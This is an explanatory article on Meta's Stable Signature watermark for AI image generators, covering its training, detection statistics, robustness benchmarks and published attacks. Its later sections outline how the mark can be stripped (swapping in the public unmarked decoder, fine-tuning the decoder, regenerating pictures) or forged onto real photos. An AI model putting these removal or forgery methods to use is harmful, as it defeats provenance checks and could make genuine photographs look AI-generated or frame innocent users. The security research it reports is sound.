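# Stable Signature: Meta's watermark built into latent diffusion image generators

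## How AI images are made, marked and detected

Stable Signature is a method for hiding an invisible mark in every picture that an AI image generator produces. It retrains the generator's last stage so that each picture comes out with the mark, a fixed string of 48 bits, already in it, whereas most watermarking tools add a mark afterwards. Fernandez, Couairon and three colleagues from Meta AI, the French computer science institute Inria and Sorbonne University introduced the method in *The Stable Signature* (2023). They posted the paper in March and presented it that October at ICCV, a leading computer vision conference. Meta announced the work and its code in a blog post on 6 October, *Stable Signature* (2023), and said it was exploring uses in its own models.

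Stable Signature is meant for open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a network learns in training) anyone can download, run and modify. A company that runs its generator on its own servers can watermark each image before sending it to the user, who has no control over that step. But people who run a downloaded model on their own computers decide which steps run, so they can skip a separate watermarking step.

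### From prompt to pixels

Stable Signature applies to latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion. A diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. During training, developers add a known amount of random noise to a picture and have a network estimate that noise, penalizing the squared difference between the estimate and the actual noise. Applying the trained network repeatedly, starting from pure noise, produces a new picture.

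Running diffusion on full-size pixels is slow. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) estimates that training the strongest pixel-based models took 150 to 1,000 days of GPU time, and that producing 50,000 sample pictures took about five days on a single high-end chip. Much of that computation went into detail too fine for anyone to notice. The paper's method instead runs diffusion on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent, and restores the fine detail at the end.

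Generation then takes two steps. First, the model starts from random noise in the latent space and gradually removes the noise over many rounds (50 in the Stable Signature experiments), guided by the user's prompt. This produces a finished latent, a small grid of numbers that determines what the picture shows and how its parts fit together. A separate network, the decoder, then expands the latent into pixels in a single pass. In Stable Diffusion, the latent is eight times smaller than the picture along each side, so a 512 by 512 pixel picture comes from a 64 by 64 grid.

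The decoder's counterpart, the encoder, compresses a picture into a latent. Developers train the two together before they train the denoising network. A model working from a text prompt alone doesn't use the encoder, but Stable Signature needs it to retrain the decoder. The encoder turns ordinary photographs into latents, and retraining adjusts the decoder's weights until the pictures it rebuilds from those latents carry the mark. Because the latents come from photographs, retraining doesn't require running the slow denoising stage.

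Every image passes through the decoder, so a watermark built into the decoder marks them all, whatever the prompt. The diffusion stage is unchanged. Many popular methods of adapting a model also leave the decoder unchanged, so a user can apply them to a marked model without disturbing the watermark. Meta's examples are DreamBooth, which trains a generator to draw a particular person or pet, and ControlNet, which adds control over layout.

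Fernandez and colleagues experimented on a 2.2-billion-parameter model that Meta had trained on 330 million licensed pairs of images and captions, rather than on Stable Diffusion itself. They gave it the same encoder and decoder as Stable Diffusion, so the decoder they altered is one that open-weight users already have.

This design is still in use. *PiD* (2026), which proposes a faster decoder, notes that several generators that do not use diffusion, including Parti and LlamaGen, also depend on a decoder to turn latents into pixels. A generator that works directly on pixels has no such decoder to hold the mark, so Meta conceded in 2023 that the method might not be "future proof".

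### A mark that one line of code could switch off

The original Stable Diffusion release included a watermark. Its documentation, a copy of which is on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes a script that generates pictures and adds an invisible watermark to help viewers identify them as machine-generated. This is a post-hoc watermark, meaning that separate software adds it to the finished picture and the model's weights are not involved. Fernandez and colleagues point out that a user could therefore prevent the watermark from being added by disabling a single line of the source code, with no loss of picture quality.

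To show the scale of the gap, Meta cited an estimate by Everypixel Journal that models from three open-source repositories had produced more than 11 billion images. The estimate does not measure how many users had removed the line of code that adds the watermark.

The model's weights produce an in-model watermark, so users can't remove it by deleting a line of code. Someone who has the weights can still try to train the mark out, but that is harder than editing code. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, a doctoral thesis by Fernandez (2025), separates this approach from another that also acts during generation but leaves the weights unchanged. Tree-Ring, for instance, adds a pattern to the random noise from which diffusion starts. It is easier to set up because it needs no retraining, but anyone running the model on their own computer can avoid it by starting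 from ordinary noise.

Watermarks built into image generators existed before 2023. One approach watermarked the whole training set so that a generator trained on it would reproduce the mark, but every new message required a new training run. Others built the mark into the training of GANs, an older type of generator, from the beginning. Fernandez and colleagues considered this risky because a single training run of Stable Diffusion cost around $600,000 in computing. Their method retrains a finished model, which takes about a minute on one GPU.

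Stable Signature adds no time to image generation, because its retrained decoder does the same amount of work as the original. In a timing test, four post-hoc methods, which mark a picture after it is generated, added between 0.11 and 0.45 seconds per picture. The test processed pictures one at a time, and batches would have been faster.

### Looking for AI images without a mark

Passive detection looks for traces that generators leave by accident, such as faint repeating patterns that appear as peaks in a picture's frequency spectrum. It needs no cooperation from the generator's maker. Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues (2022), in *On the detection of synthetic images generated by diffusion models*, tested four passive detectors on pictures from twelve generators. They trained the detectors on pictures from one older generator, ProGAN, and ran them first on clean files and then on files cropped,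 resized and compressed, much as social networks do.

The best detector averaged 76% accuracy on the clean files and 62% on the processed ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of the shortfall came from a badly placed cut-off between real and fake, since the detector still scored a fake image above a real one about 91% of the time. After training on latent diffusion images, the same detector was at least 97% accurate on Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion images, even processed ones, but it did no better than chance on images from DALL·E 2, which leaves different traces.

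Fernandez and colleagues used as their baseline the best passive detection method they knew of, which caught about half of generated images at a false positive rate of around 1 in 100. On a platform that receives 1 billion images a day, nearly all of them genuine, that method would wrongly flag about 10 million images daily while catching about half of the fakes. Meta claimed that Stable Signature could catch the same share at a false positive rate of 1 in 10 billion, which would wrongly flag about one image every ten days on that platform.

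The 2023 comparison is somewhat lopsided, because a passive detector has to cope with pictures from generators whose makers did nothing to make them detectable, while Stable Signature finds only pictures from models that someone marked beforehand. A platform that wants to catch everything would need both. Fernandez was still no more hopeful about passive methods in 2025. The thesis cites a leading detector whose accuracy dropped to chance when researchers saved the generated pictures as JPEGs. All the genuine pictures in its training set had been JPEGs, so the detector had in effect been recognising the file format.

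### Alice and Bob

Fernandez and colleagues explain the uses of the mark through two characters from cryptography, Alice and Bob. Alice owns a generator and distributes copies of it, and Bob is one of the recipients. Alice keeps the extractor, a separate network that reads 48 bits from any picture, marked or not.

To detect whether its model made a given picture, a developer puts one signature into the decoder before releasing it, so every copy of the decoder carries the same bits. A platform working with the developer could then block or label pictures that match the signature.

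Identification means finding whose copy of the model made a picture. Alice gives each user a decoder with its own random signature and keeps a list of who received which. If a picture breaks her rules, she reads its bits and looks for the closest signature on her list. She needs a new decoder for every user, so it helps that retraining one takes only a minute.

Using the signature to identify users suits a company that licenses its model to known customers. It works much less well for a public download, because everyone gets the same file and the signature can identify only the model or its version. Even if each user has a separate copy, the signature identifies only the copy, so if a user shares theirs, images made by other people will be traced to that user.

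### How many matching bits are enough

Cropping and compression damage some of the bits, so Alice cannot require all 48 to match. She counts how many of the bits she reads match her signature, and flags the picture if the count reaches a threshold. The right threshold depends on how often an unmarked picture would reach it by chance.

For an unmarked picture, each bit the extractor returns should agree with Alice's signature half the time. The number of matches then follows the same binomial distribution as the number of heads in 48 coin tosses, with an average of 24 and a standard deviation of about 3.5. The chance of at least *t* matches is the number of 48-bit strings that agree with the signature in *t* or more places, divided by 2^48 (about 281 trillion), the number of possible strings.

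At a threshold of 41 matching bits, about 88 million strings qualify. Dividing by the total number of possible strings gives about 3 false alarms in 10 million unmarked pictures, or roughly 310 a day on a platform with 1 billion daily uploads. Lowering the threshold to 40 raises the rate more than fivefold, to about 1.7 in a million. If Alice wants no more than one false alarm in a million, she has to require at least 41 matching bits, which allows up to seven wrong ones.

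Identification makes accidental matches more likely, because Alice compares each picture with every signature on her list. With *N* users and a false positive rate of *p* for each comparison, the chance that at least one signature matches by accident is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. This is very close to *Np* when *Np* is small, so having a thousand users makes a false alarm about a thousand times as likely.

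| Matches required (at least) | False positive rate, 1 signature | False positive rate, 1,000 signatures |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.7 in a million | 1.7 in a thousand |
| 41 | 3.1 in 10 million | 3.1 in 10 thousand |
| 43 | 6.8 in a billion | 6.8 in a million |
| 44 | 7.6 in 10 billion | 7.6 in 10 million |

With 1,000 users, keeping the false positive rate under one in a million requires at least 44 of the 48 bits to match, so only four can be wrong. With 100,000 users, the threshold rises to 46. As Alice distributes more copies of the model, an image can therefore take less damage before she can no longer trace it.

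The paper is slightly inconsistent about the threshold. Its rule flags a picture with at least the threshold number of matches, but its formula counts only pictures with more than that number. The reported thresholds, 41 for one user and 44 for 1,000, fit "at least", and Fernandez uses "at least" when restating the test in the thesis.

A high threshold also protects innocent users. Alice draws the signatures at random, so a picture from one user's copy matches another user's signature only by chance, as an unmarked picture would. Fernandez and colleagues retrained 1,000 decoders, made 100 pictures with each, and never accused the wrong user. When they added unused signatures to the list to imitate 100,000 users, they still traced 98% of unedited pictures to the right copy, though editing lowers that share.

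The false positive calculation assumes that the extractor's bits behave like fair coin flips on unmarked pictures, but at first one bit came out as 1 about 95% of the time. A correction at the end of the extractor's training reduced the figure for the most biased bit to 68%, still well above the assumed 50%. The researchers therefore measured the false positive rate directly, using ten random signatures and 1.4 million unmarked photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection. The observed rate followed the formula closely. Below one in a million, it was slightly lower than predicted, meaning the formula overestimated false positives in that range.

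That check covered false alarm rates down to about 1 in 10 million. Rates of one in a billion or less come from the formula alone, because 14 million comparisons are too few to measure them. The measured rates are also averages over ten signatures. Some bits are still lopsided, so an unlucky signature could produce more false alarms than the average. Alice could guard against this by testing a candidate signature on a large set of ordinary photographs before she builds it into a decoder.

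## How the mark is trained into the decoder and survives editing

Stable Signature requires two rounds of training. In the first, which is needed only once, the developer trains an extractor to read hidden bits from pictures even after someone has edited them. In the second, the developer retrains the decoder, repeating this round for each new signature.

### Training the extractor

Fernandez and colleagues based the first round on HiDDeN, a 2018 watermarking method that trains two networks together, an embedder and an extractor. The embedder takes a photograph and a random 48-bit message and produces a pattern of small pixel changes. Adding this pattern to the photograph marks it. The extractor tries to recover the message from the marked photograph. It outputs one number per bit, and a positive number counts as a 1 and a negative number as a 0.

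Before the marked picture reaches the extractor, the training software randomly crops it, resizes it or leaves it alone. Half the time, it then compresses the result as a JPEG at a quality setting of 50 or 80. (The researchers describe 70 to 80 as low quality, so 50 is severe.) The two networks therefore have to learn patterns that survive these edits. Training took about a day on eight GPUs, using photographs from COCO, a standard research collection.

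Fernandez and colleagues then discard the embedder. HiDDeN normally includes penalties that keep the embedder's changes hard to see, but the researchers dropped them because nobody would look at this embedder's pictures. Without the penalties, the extractor recovered bits more accurately and could handle longer messages.

### Making the bits behave like coin flips

Alice's false positive calculation treats the bits read from an unmarked picture as independent, fair coin flips. The newly trained extractor breaks that assumption in two ways. Some bits strongly favour one value, including the one that came out as 1 about 95% of the time. If Alice's signature has a 1 in that position, nearly every unmarked picture will match it there. Some bits also tend to change together, so matches cluster and very high match counts are more common than the formula predicts.

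The correction is called whitening. Fernandez and colleagues ran the extractor on 10,000 ordinary photographs and recorded the average of each output and how the outputs varied together. They then added a final layer that subtracts the averages, recombines the outputs into 48 uncorrelated ones and rescales them to the same spread. The layer converts the raw outputs *y* to Λ^(−1/2) Uᵀ (*y* − μ), where μ contains the averages, and U and Λ contain the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the outputs' covariance matrix.

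Whitening doesn't remove all the bias. The most biased bit still reached 68% after whitening, compared with 52% in a simulation of 5,000 truly random messages. One likely reason is that the researchers fitted the whitening to photographs but measured the remaining bias on generated pictures.

Gesny, Giboulot and colleagues (2025), including Furon, who also worked on Stable Signature, measured the effect of whitening in *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models*. They first ran the extractor without whitening on a million unmarked pictures. With randomly drawn signatures, the average false positive rate matched the theory. But when they chose a signature that followed the extractor's biases, the rate was about one in 100, where the theory predicted one in a million. A dishonest vendor could use such a signature to make a watermark look far more robust than it is. With whitening, the measured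 rate matched the theory for both kinds of signature, down to about one in a million.

### Retraining the decoder

To build a signature into the decoder, Alice first fixes its 48 bits. Two decoders then each rebuild a picture from the latent of the same photograph. One is the original decoder, and the other is the copy that Alice is retraining. The extractor, whose weights no longer change, reads the copy's picture. Training then adjusts the copy's weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the result is from what Alice wants:

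L = L_m + λ L_i

The message term, L_m, compares the extractor's output with Alice's signature. For each bit, a standard function converts the output into a probability *p* that the bit is 1. The term adds −log *p* to the loss if the signature's bit is 1 and −log(1 − *p*) if it is 0. A correct reading with 95% confidence adds only 0.05, while a wrong reading with the same confidence adds 3.

The perceptual term, L_i, compares the two decoders' pictures with each other, not with the photograph, so the copy is not penalized for losing detail that the original decoder would also lose. Fernandez and colleagues chose Watson-VGG, a measure that imitates human vision by giving less weight to changes that brightness or texture would hide. The number λ sets the weight of picture quality relative to readable bits. Its default is 0.2 in the published paper and 2.0 in the preprint, but the paper's later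 experiments on the setting fit 0.2.

The minute of retraining consists of 100 steps with four photographs each, so it needs only 400 photographs. Retraining does not change the diffusion stage, so the marked and unmarked models produce the same latent from the same prompt and starting noise. Their pictures differ only in how the decoder turns that latent into pixels.

### Where the robustness comes from

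The second round of training involves no cropping or compression, yet the finished mark survives both because the extractor learned in the first round to rely on patterns that survive editing. The decoder can lower the message term of its loss only by producing patterns that this extractor detects, so it learns to produce ones that survive editing too.

Fernandez and colleagues tested this explanation by training one extractor with simulated edits and another without. They then retrained a decoder with each and measured bit accuracy, the share of signature bits read correctly, which is 50% with random guessing.

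| Edit to the generated picture | Bit accuracy, no edits in training | Bit accuracy, edits in training |
|---|---|---|
| Cropped to 10% of its area | 100% | 100% |
| Brightness doubled | 99% | 99% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 50% | 90% |
| Rotated by 90 degrees | 56% | 99% |
| Resized to 70% of its area | 48% | 91% |

The mark survives cropping and brightness changes without special training, but JPEG compression and resizing erase it completely unless training includes those edits. These results come from a small experiment with 16-bit messages and extractors trained on 128-by-128-pixel images, so they show the effect of training but don't predict how well the full 48-bit version works. The researchers also found that each added edit makes training harder, so a developer can't include every possible edit.

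The full-size extractor described in the paper was trained on crops, resizing and JPEG compression, but not on rotation. Gesny and colleagues found that the Stable Signature extractor they used failed on images rotated by 90 degrees. *GaussMarker* (2025), which proposes a rival watermark, notes that an extractor in Meta's public code was trained on more edits, including blur and rotation, and that this slightly reduced picture quality. Outside tests of "Stable Signature" may therefore disagree partly because they use different extractors.

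Discarding the embedder also has a drawback, because it leaves the extractor's readings as the only guide in Stable Signature's loss to what the mark should look like. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues, 2026, with Fernandez again a co-author) introduced DistSeal, a newer Meta method that keeps the embedder. Its decoder learns to copy pictures that the embedder has marked, with the extractor's readings as an extra guide.

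Rebuffi and colleagues trained the decoder of a more recent generator with Stable Signature's loss and with DistSeal, starting from the same 64-bit embedder and extractor. Both versions reached almost 100% bit accuracy on unedited pictures, and they were within two percentage points of each other on single edits. On pictures that had been cropped, darkened and compressed, Stable Signature's loss reached at best 78%, against 91% for DistSeal. The comparison used only Stable Signature's loss, not its original extractor, but it suggests that the 2023 method lost some robustness by discarding the embedder.

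### Results on ordinary edits

For the main test, Fernandez and colleagues retrained the decoder of Meta's 2.2-billion-parameter model with ten different signatures. They generated 1,000 pictures with each, using COCO captions as prompts, then edited the pictures with common tools.

| Edit | Bit accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| Text added, sharpened or more saturated | 99% |
| Contrast doubled | 98% |
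| Brightness doubled | 97% |
| Cropped to 10% of its area | 95% |
| Resized to 70% of its area | 91% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 88% |
| Combined: half cropped away, brightened, JPEG quality 80 | 92% |

Strong compression did the most damage. Gesny and colleagues attribute this to the mark being mostly in the image's fine detail, since JPEG saves space largely by discarding such detail. The mark ends up there because the decoder works like an advanced upscaler, adding fine detail to a coarse latent.

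The mark also depends on texture in the image. Fernandez and colleagues report that the signature cannot be read from a crop showing only blue sky. They therefore used central crops, so the 95% figure describes a typical crop from the middle of a picture. Very uniform pictures also account for most of the errors on unedited files.

Bit accuracy was similar when the model edited existing pictures or enlarged small ones. The exception was inpainting, in which the model fills in a missing patch of a photograph. If the user pastes only the new patch back into the original photograph, the mark covers only that patch, which averaged 27% of the picture in the test. Bit accuracy then fell to 89% before any editing and to 73% after JPEG compression at quality 50.

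The paper reports bit accuracy of 88% for ordinary generated pictures after JPEG compression and 85% for enlarged pictures after resizing, although its main text says that accuracy is "always above 0.9" except in this inpainting case. In his thesis, Fernandez changed "always" to "most often".

### From bits to detected pictures

A high bit accuracy does not guarantee a high detection rate, because Alice needs nearly all the bits to match. For a false positive rate of one in a billion, she needs at least 44 of the 48. Fernandez and colleagues report that, at that setting, the test detects the mark in 99% of unedited pictures, 84% of those cropped to a tenth of their area and 65% of those with the combined edits.

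The last figure is much lower than the 92% bit accuracy because the average picture with combined edits has 44.2 of its 48 bits correct. That is almost exactly the threshold, so one more wrong bit can push a picture below it. If each bit had an independent 8% chance of being wrong, 66% of pictures would have four errors or fewer, which is close to the reported 65%.

For the severe crop, the same calculation predicts that 91% of pictures would pass, but the reported figure is 84%. Errors probably cluster in pictures that carry the mark badly, such as those with large flat areas. If so, Alice will miss some kinds of picture much more often than average.

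Identification is even harder, because the threshold rises with the number of users. With 100,000 users, the success rate falls from 98% on unedited pictures to 40% after the combined edits. The researchers argue that this may still deter misuse, because if someone publishes three edited pictures, Alice has about an 80% chance of tracing at least one. That estimate treats the three pictures as independent, and a user who mostly makes flat graphics would run a smaller risk.

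Gesny and colleagues repeated the detection test on three openly available generators, with a stricter false positive rate of one in 10 billion. They averaged the results over unedited pictures and five fairly mild edits, such as JPEG compression and cropping away half the picture. Stable Signature detected between 49% and 57% of the pictures, depending on the generator. This fits Meta's 2023 figure of about half at the same false positive rate. In both cases, the false positive rate was calculated with the formula, not measured directly.

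### What the mark does to the picture

Fernandez and colleagues used two measures of picture quality. The first, PSNR, compares two pictures pixel by pixel and gives a higher score the closer they are. Marked pictures averaged about 30 dB against the pictures that the original decoder made from the same latents, which corresponds to a typical pixel difference of about 3% of the full brightness range. The researchers concede that this score is "a bit low" for a watermark, but argue that it matters little because users receive only the marked version and have nothing to compare it with.

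The second measure was FID, which compares the overall statistics of generated pictures with those of real photographs. Lower scores mean a closer match. The score was 19.6 with the mark, 0.3 lower than without it, so the mark made almost no difference. The researchers also judged from examples that even a trained eye can hardly see the change, because the decoder learned to put the mark in textured areas and leave plain backgrounds alone.

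A developer can trade image quality for robustness by changing λ. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.8 improved PSNR from 29.7 to 31.4 dB but cut bit accuracy on the combined edits from 90% to 85%. Lowering it to 0.025 raised bit accuracy to 95% but reduced PSNR to 24.6 dB, low enough for flaws to become visible. If bit errors were independent, raising accuracy from 85% to 95% would increase the share of pictures detected at the 44-bit threshold from about 13% to about 91%.

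### Comparison with marks added afterwards

Fernandez and colleagues compared Stable Signature with four post-hoc watermarks, using their own implementations and 5,000 generated pictures. DCT-DWT came with the original Stable Diffusion release. SSL Watermark and FNNS adjust each picture repeatedly until an extractor reads the right message. The fourth, HiDDeN, uses the embedder that Stable Signature discards.

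| Method | PSNR | Unedited | Cropped to 10% | Combined edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCT-DWT | 39.5 dB | 86% | 52% | 51% |
| SSL Watermark | 31.1 dB | 100% | 73% | 66% |
| FNNS | 32.1 dB | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| HiDDeN | 32.0 dB | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Stable Signature | 30.0 dB | 99% | 95% | 92% |

The last three columns give bit accuracy. Stable Signature easily beats the watermark that Stable Diffusion shipped with, which hardly survives editing. But HiDDeN does better on edited pictures, and the gap is larger than the bit accuracies suggest. At 98% bit accuracy, an edited picture has about one wrong bit on average, so nearly every picture would reach 44 matches.

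Fernandez and colleagues discount HiDDeN's score because they had not whitened its extractor. The extractor's bits are biased and correlated, so 44 matches would not guarantee a false positive rate of one in a billion. They also saw more visible flaws in the post-hoc images. The objection about false positives is valid for their test, but it isn't a permanent weakness of post-hoc methods, because Gesny and colleagues later whitened the extractors of two others, TrustMark and VideoSeal, without retraining them. Fernandez and colleagues did not test whether HiDDeN would still score higher after whitening.

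Newer post-hoc marks are even more robust. In tests by Gesny and colleagues, VideoSeal, which hides 256 bits, was detected in nearly every picture at the false positive rate where Stable Signature was detected in about half. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a post-hoc mark that kept 97% bit accuracy after their combined edits. When they trained a decoder to produce the same mark, accuracy after those edits fell to 66% at best. They suggest the decoder lacks the capacity to reproduce such fine pixel patterns.

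A developer who builds the mark into the decoder therefore gives up some robustness to editing in return for a mark that users can't simply switch off. Fernandez suggests in his thesis that a post-hoc mark may be better for a model that stays on a company's servers. He calls Stable Signature's intrusiveness its biggest drawback, because the company has to modify every model it runs and recheck its picture quality, whereas one post-hoc tool can serve them all.

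## Deliberate removal and forgery

How easily users can remove or forge the mark depends on whether they have only a marked image, or also the extractor or the model's weights. Fernandez and colleagues tested attacks of each kind in 2023, and other researchers have since found stronger ones.

### Attacks that need only the picture

An autoencoder (an encoder and decoder pair) loses some fine detail when it compresses and rebuilds a picture, which might also remove the watermark. Fernandez and colleagues ran 1,000 marked pictures through several autoencoders unrelated to their generator. Bit accuracy fell close to 50%, the level expected from guessing, only under heavy compression that lowered PSNR below 26 dB and visibly damaged the pictures.

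The generator's own autoencoder did far better, erasing the mark while keeping PSNR above 29 dB. Marked pictures have a PSNR of only about 30 dB before any attack, so the attack did almost no extra damage. The encoder converts the marked picture to a latent close to its original one, and the unmarked decoder then reconstructs the fine detail without the mark.

Fernandez and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because Alice doesn't have to release the original decoder. But the original decoder in their experiments was Stable Diffusion's, which was already public. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can even more easily replace the marked decoder with the unmarked one.

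Stable Signature is therefore secure only if no compatible unmarked decoder is in circulation. Releasing a marked version of a model doesn't protect it if the unmarked version is already public, and a new model that reuses a public decoder has the same problem.

Independent tests have produced less favorable results than the 2023 paper. *WAVES* (2024), a benchmark for image watermarks, compared Stable Signature with Tree-Ring and with StegaStamp, which adds its mark after an image is made. Stable Signature was the least robust overall. It was fairly robust to ordinary distortions but vulnerable to almost all "regeneration" attacks, which rebuild a picture with another generative model.

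Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in more detail in *MARKNULL*, testing 100 pictures from a copy of Stable Diffusion 2.1 marked with Stable Signature. They assumed an attacker who can use a public image generator but has no access to the extractor and doesn't know which watermark a picture carries.

| Attack | Bit accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.8% |
| Brightness or contrast changed | 98% |
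| UnMarker, which alters pixel patterns | 93% |
| JPEG compression | 80% |
| Rebuilt with a neural autoencoder | 63% |
| Regenerated with a diffusion model | 49% |
| MarkNull, the study's own attack | 49% |

Four other recent attacks also brought bit accuracy down to 47% or 48%. Alice's one-in-a-million threshold of 41 matches is about 85% bit accuracy, so even the JPEG compression in this test pushed the average picture below it. An older attack from 2024, plain regeneration with a diffusion model, erased the mark as completely as MarkNull and scored only slightly lower on the study's combined measure of picture quality (3.90 against 4.09).

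The attacker's generator in these tests was Stable Diffusion 1.5, which is related to the target model. The study's theoretical argument also relies on the two models sharing a latent space, so the test resembles the 2023 attack that used the generator's own autoencoder. The attacks might work less well against a model with a private autoencoder. However, most of the attacks also removed SynthID, Google's post-hoc mark, from all 20 pictures that Cao and colleagues made with Google's Imagen 3, so a close match between the models isn't always necessary.

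Evidence that much simpler attacks work is weaker. In *When There Is No Decoder*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested a watermark like Stable Signature (the "decoder" in the title is the watermark extractor). Blurring pictures and then restoring them with a deblurring network reduced bit accuracy to 49%. But they used only 20 pictures, and the blur was stronger than the level they judged would keep the results close to the originals. Adding noise along the edges of objects either left the watermark intact or visibly spoiled the picture.

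A platform could also try to detect the attack. Cao and colleagues ran pictures backwards through a diffusion model and regenerated them, and found that attacked pictures usually changed more than untouched ones. The two groups still overlapped, especially for a faster version of MarkNull that takes half a second per picture.

### If the extractor leaks

Someone with the extractor can work out which small changes to a picture will change the bits it extracts. Fernandez and colleagues used this to replace the signature with a random message, which distorted the picture less than compressing it with an unrelated autoencoder.

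An attacker with the extractor could also forge Alice's signature on an ordinary photograph, which would then appear to come from her model. If the attacker has a picture made by another user, they could copy that user's signature and frame them. Fernandez and colleagues raise this danger but report no test of it, and conclude that the extractor must stay private. Alice's low false positive rate does not protect against forgery, because it covers only accidental matches.

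Secrecy makes public checking difficult. If only Alice can read the mark, a newspaper has to send her a picture and trust her answer. If she gives the extractor to many platforms, more people can check pictures, but a leak becomes more likely. She could instead offer a checking service and keep the extractor on her own servers. Wu and colleagues describe attacks that alter a picture and query such a service repeatedly, although they note that so many queries could look suspicious.

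A leak would also be hard to repair. Alice could train a new extractor and retrain her decoder to match, but copies people had already downloaded would keep producing the old mark. Meta's public code includes an extractor, so a developer who wants a secure mark has to train a private one.

Attackers can forge some other watermarks without any extractor. In *Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks*, Zhu, Wang and Gao (2026) tested seven watermarks that act during diffusion, including Tree-Ring. One attack needed only a single marked picture. For three of the seven watermarks, the detector accepted every forgery, at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked pictures. Zhu and colleagues did not test Stable Signature, and their results don't carry over to it directly, because the attack imitates a marked picture's starting noise and Stable Signature doesn't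 change that noise.

### Attacks on the model itself

Forgery is even simpler for someone who has downloaded a marked model. They can run a genuine photograph through the model's encoder and marked decoder, and the rebuilt version will carry the signature. In the 2023 inpainting test, the extractor read 99% of the bits correctly when the model rebuilt the whole photograph rather than only the missing patch. The mark shows that a picture has passed through the decoder, but not that the model generated its content. Someone could therefore make a real news photograph look AI-generated.

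Removing the mark from the model is more useful to an attacker than cleaning pictures one at a time, because every later picture comes out unmarked. Fernandez and colleagues tried this by training a marked decoder further, but found it difficult to reduce bit accuracy much without causing visible flaws in the pictures.

The mark also survived two common ways of shrinking a model. Bit accuracy was still 99% after the researchers reduced the precision of the decoder's weights to 4 bits each, and 95% after they deleted 60% of the weights. In both cases, picture quality deteriorated faster than the mark.

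#### Users who combine their copies

When each user has a copy of the model with its own signature, two users can average the weights of their copies to hide which one made a picture. Fernandez and colleagues tested this with random pairs drawn from ten marked decoders. The extractor still recovered the bits that the two signatures shared, but its output was random for the bits that differed. The same happened when users averaged their pictures instead of their models.

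Two random 48-bit signatures agree in about 24 places. A picture from the averaged model therefore matches each user's signature in about 36 places, the 24 shared bits plus half of the rest by chance. With 1,000 users, Alice needs 44 matches to trace a picture, so she would trace this one to neither user. She can't lower the threshold to 36, because there is about a 30% chance that some innocent user's signature would match that well.

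Fernandez and colleagues suggest choosing signatures with traitor-tracing codes, which are designed to identify people who mix their copies, but did not test any. Averaging copies threatens only identification, because if every copy carries the same signature, all the bits agree and the watermark survives.

#### The Duke attack

About a year after the finding that retraining spoils the pictures, Hu, Jiang and colleagues showed in *Stable Signature is Unstable* (May 2024) that a better retraining method could remove the mark with little visible loss of quality. The Duke University team started with a marked copy of Stable Diffusion 2.1 and retrained its decoder to reproduce ordinary, unmarked photographs. They needed neither the extractor nor an unmarked decoder.

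Over 94% of the retrained model's pictures escaped detection with each of the three public photo collections the team used for retraining. Bit accuracy fell below 66%, or about 32 of the 48 bits. That is still better than guessing, so a trace of the mark may remain, but it is too weak to identify an individual picture. PSNR relative to the marked model's pictures was about 29.5 dB, so removing the mark changed the pictures about as much as adding it had. When the team repeated the 2023 attack for comparison, it produced blurry pictures.

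The cost depended on whether the attacker had the model's encoder, which Stable Diffusion's developers had released.

| | With the encoder | Without the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining time on one GPU | 14 minutes | about 6 days |
| PSNR against marked pictures | 29.5 dB | 29.4 dB |

Keeping the encoder private therefore slows the attack but doesn't prevent it. Four GPUs would cut the six days to about a day and a half, and only one person has to do the work, because they can share the cleaned decoder with everyone. Hu and colleagues also tested an attack that uses a leaked extractor, which changed the pictures less but took almost 11 minutes for each one.

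The test had only 100 pictures, so the true escape rate could be several percentage points higher or lower. The paper defines "evasion rate" as the share of pictures detected as marked, which is evidently a mistake, since the average bit accuracy was far below the detection threshold.

Hu and colleagues counted a picture as marked if more than 77% of its bits matched, or about 38 of 48. The 2023 paper used a stricter threshold of 41 matches. The looser threshold doesn't exaggerate the attack's success, because at least as many pictures would have escaped the stricter one.

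Hu and colleagues report FID scores below 27.5, but these compare the retrained model's pictures with the marked model's, not with real photographs as in the 2023 paper. Comparing the two papers' scores therefore doesn't show how much the attack reduced image quality. The PSNR and the team's example pictures, which look almost the same before and after the attack, are better evidence that the loss was small.

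Wu and colleagues had less consistent results with a different kind of retraining. They trained a marked generator to carry a new message, using a substitute extractor they had built. Bit accuracy fell to between 64% and 89%, depending on the new message's length and the substitute's design. They also tried three defences that combine readings from several slightly altered copies of a picture. The best raised bit accuracy by at most nine percentage points.

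### Later designs

Later designs change how the mark gets into the model or where in the model it sits. DistSeal, the Meta method that trains a decoder to copy marked pictures, can also put the mark in the main network, which produces the latent. To do this, Rebuffi and colleagues mark the latents of the network's training pictures and continue training the network on them, so that it learns to produce marked latents. They released DistSeal in January 2026, and it appeared at the machine learning conference ICML that year.

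Rebuffi and colleagues tested both options on a diffusion model and on an autoregressive model, which builds a picture piece by piece. They generated 50,000 pictures with each version and used 64-bit messages.

| Model | Location of the mark | Average bit accuracy | Bit accuracy, combined edits | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | Decoder | 97% | 91% | 11.5 |
| Diffusion | Main network | 95% | 83% | 10.9 |
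| Autoregressive | Decoder | 91% | 70% | 3.6 |
| Autoregressive | Main network | 89% | 77% | 3.3 |

Marking the main network gave slightly better images than marking the decoder, and the diffusion model's FID with this method was close to the unmarked version's 10.7. Marking the decoder gave slightly higher bit accuracy on average, but lower accuracy on the combined edits in the autoregressive model.

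If an unmarked decoder is already public, it is better to mark the main network, because the latent then carries the mark before any decoder processes it. When Rebuffi and colleagues replaced the marked autoregressive model's decoder with a different version, bit accuracy on unedited pictures rose from 95% to 96%.

Further training can erase the mark. Rebuffi and colleagues tested this with LoRA, a popular way to customize a model that takes little compute, using 50 unmarked pictures of one type of subject. Bit accuracy was 82% for the diffusion model and 76% for the autoregressive one after gentle training, and 70% and 65% after more aggressive training.

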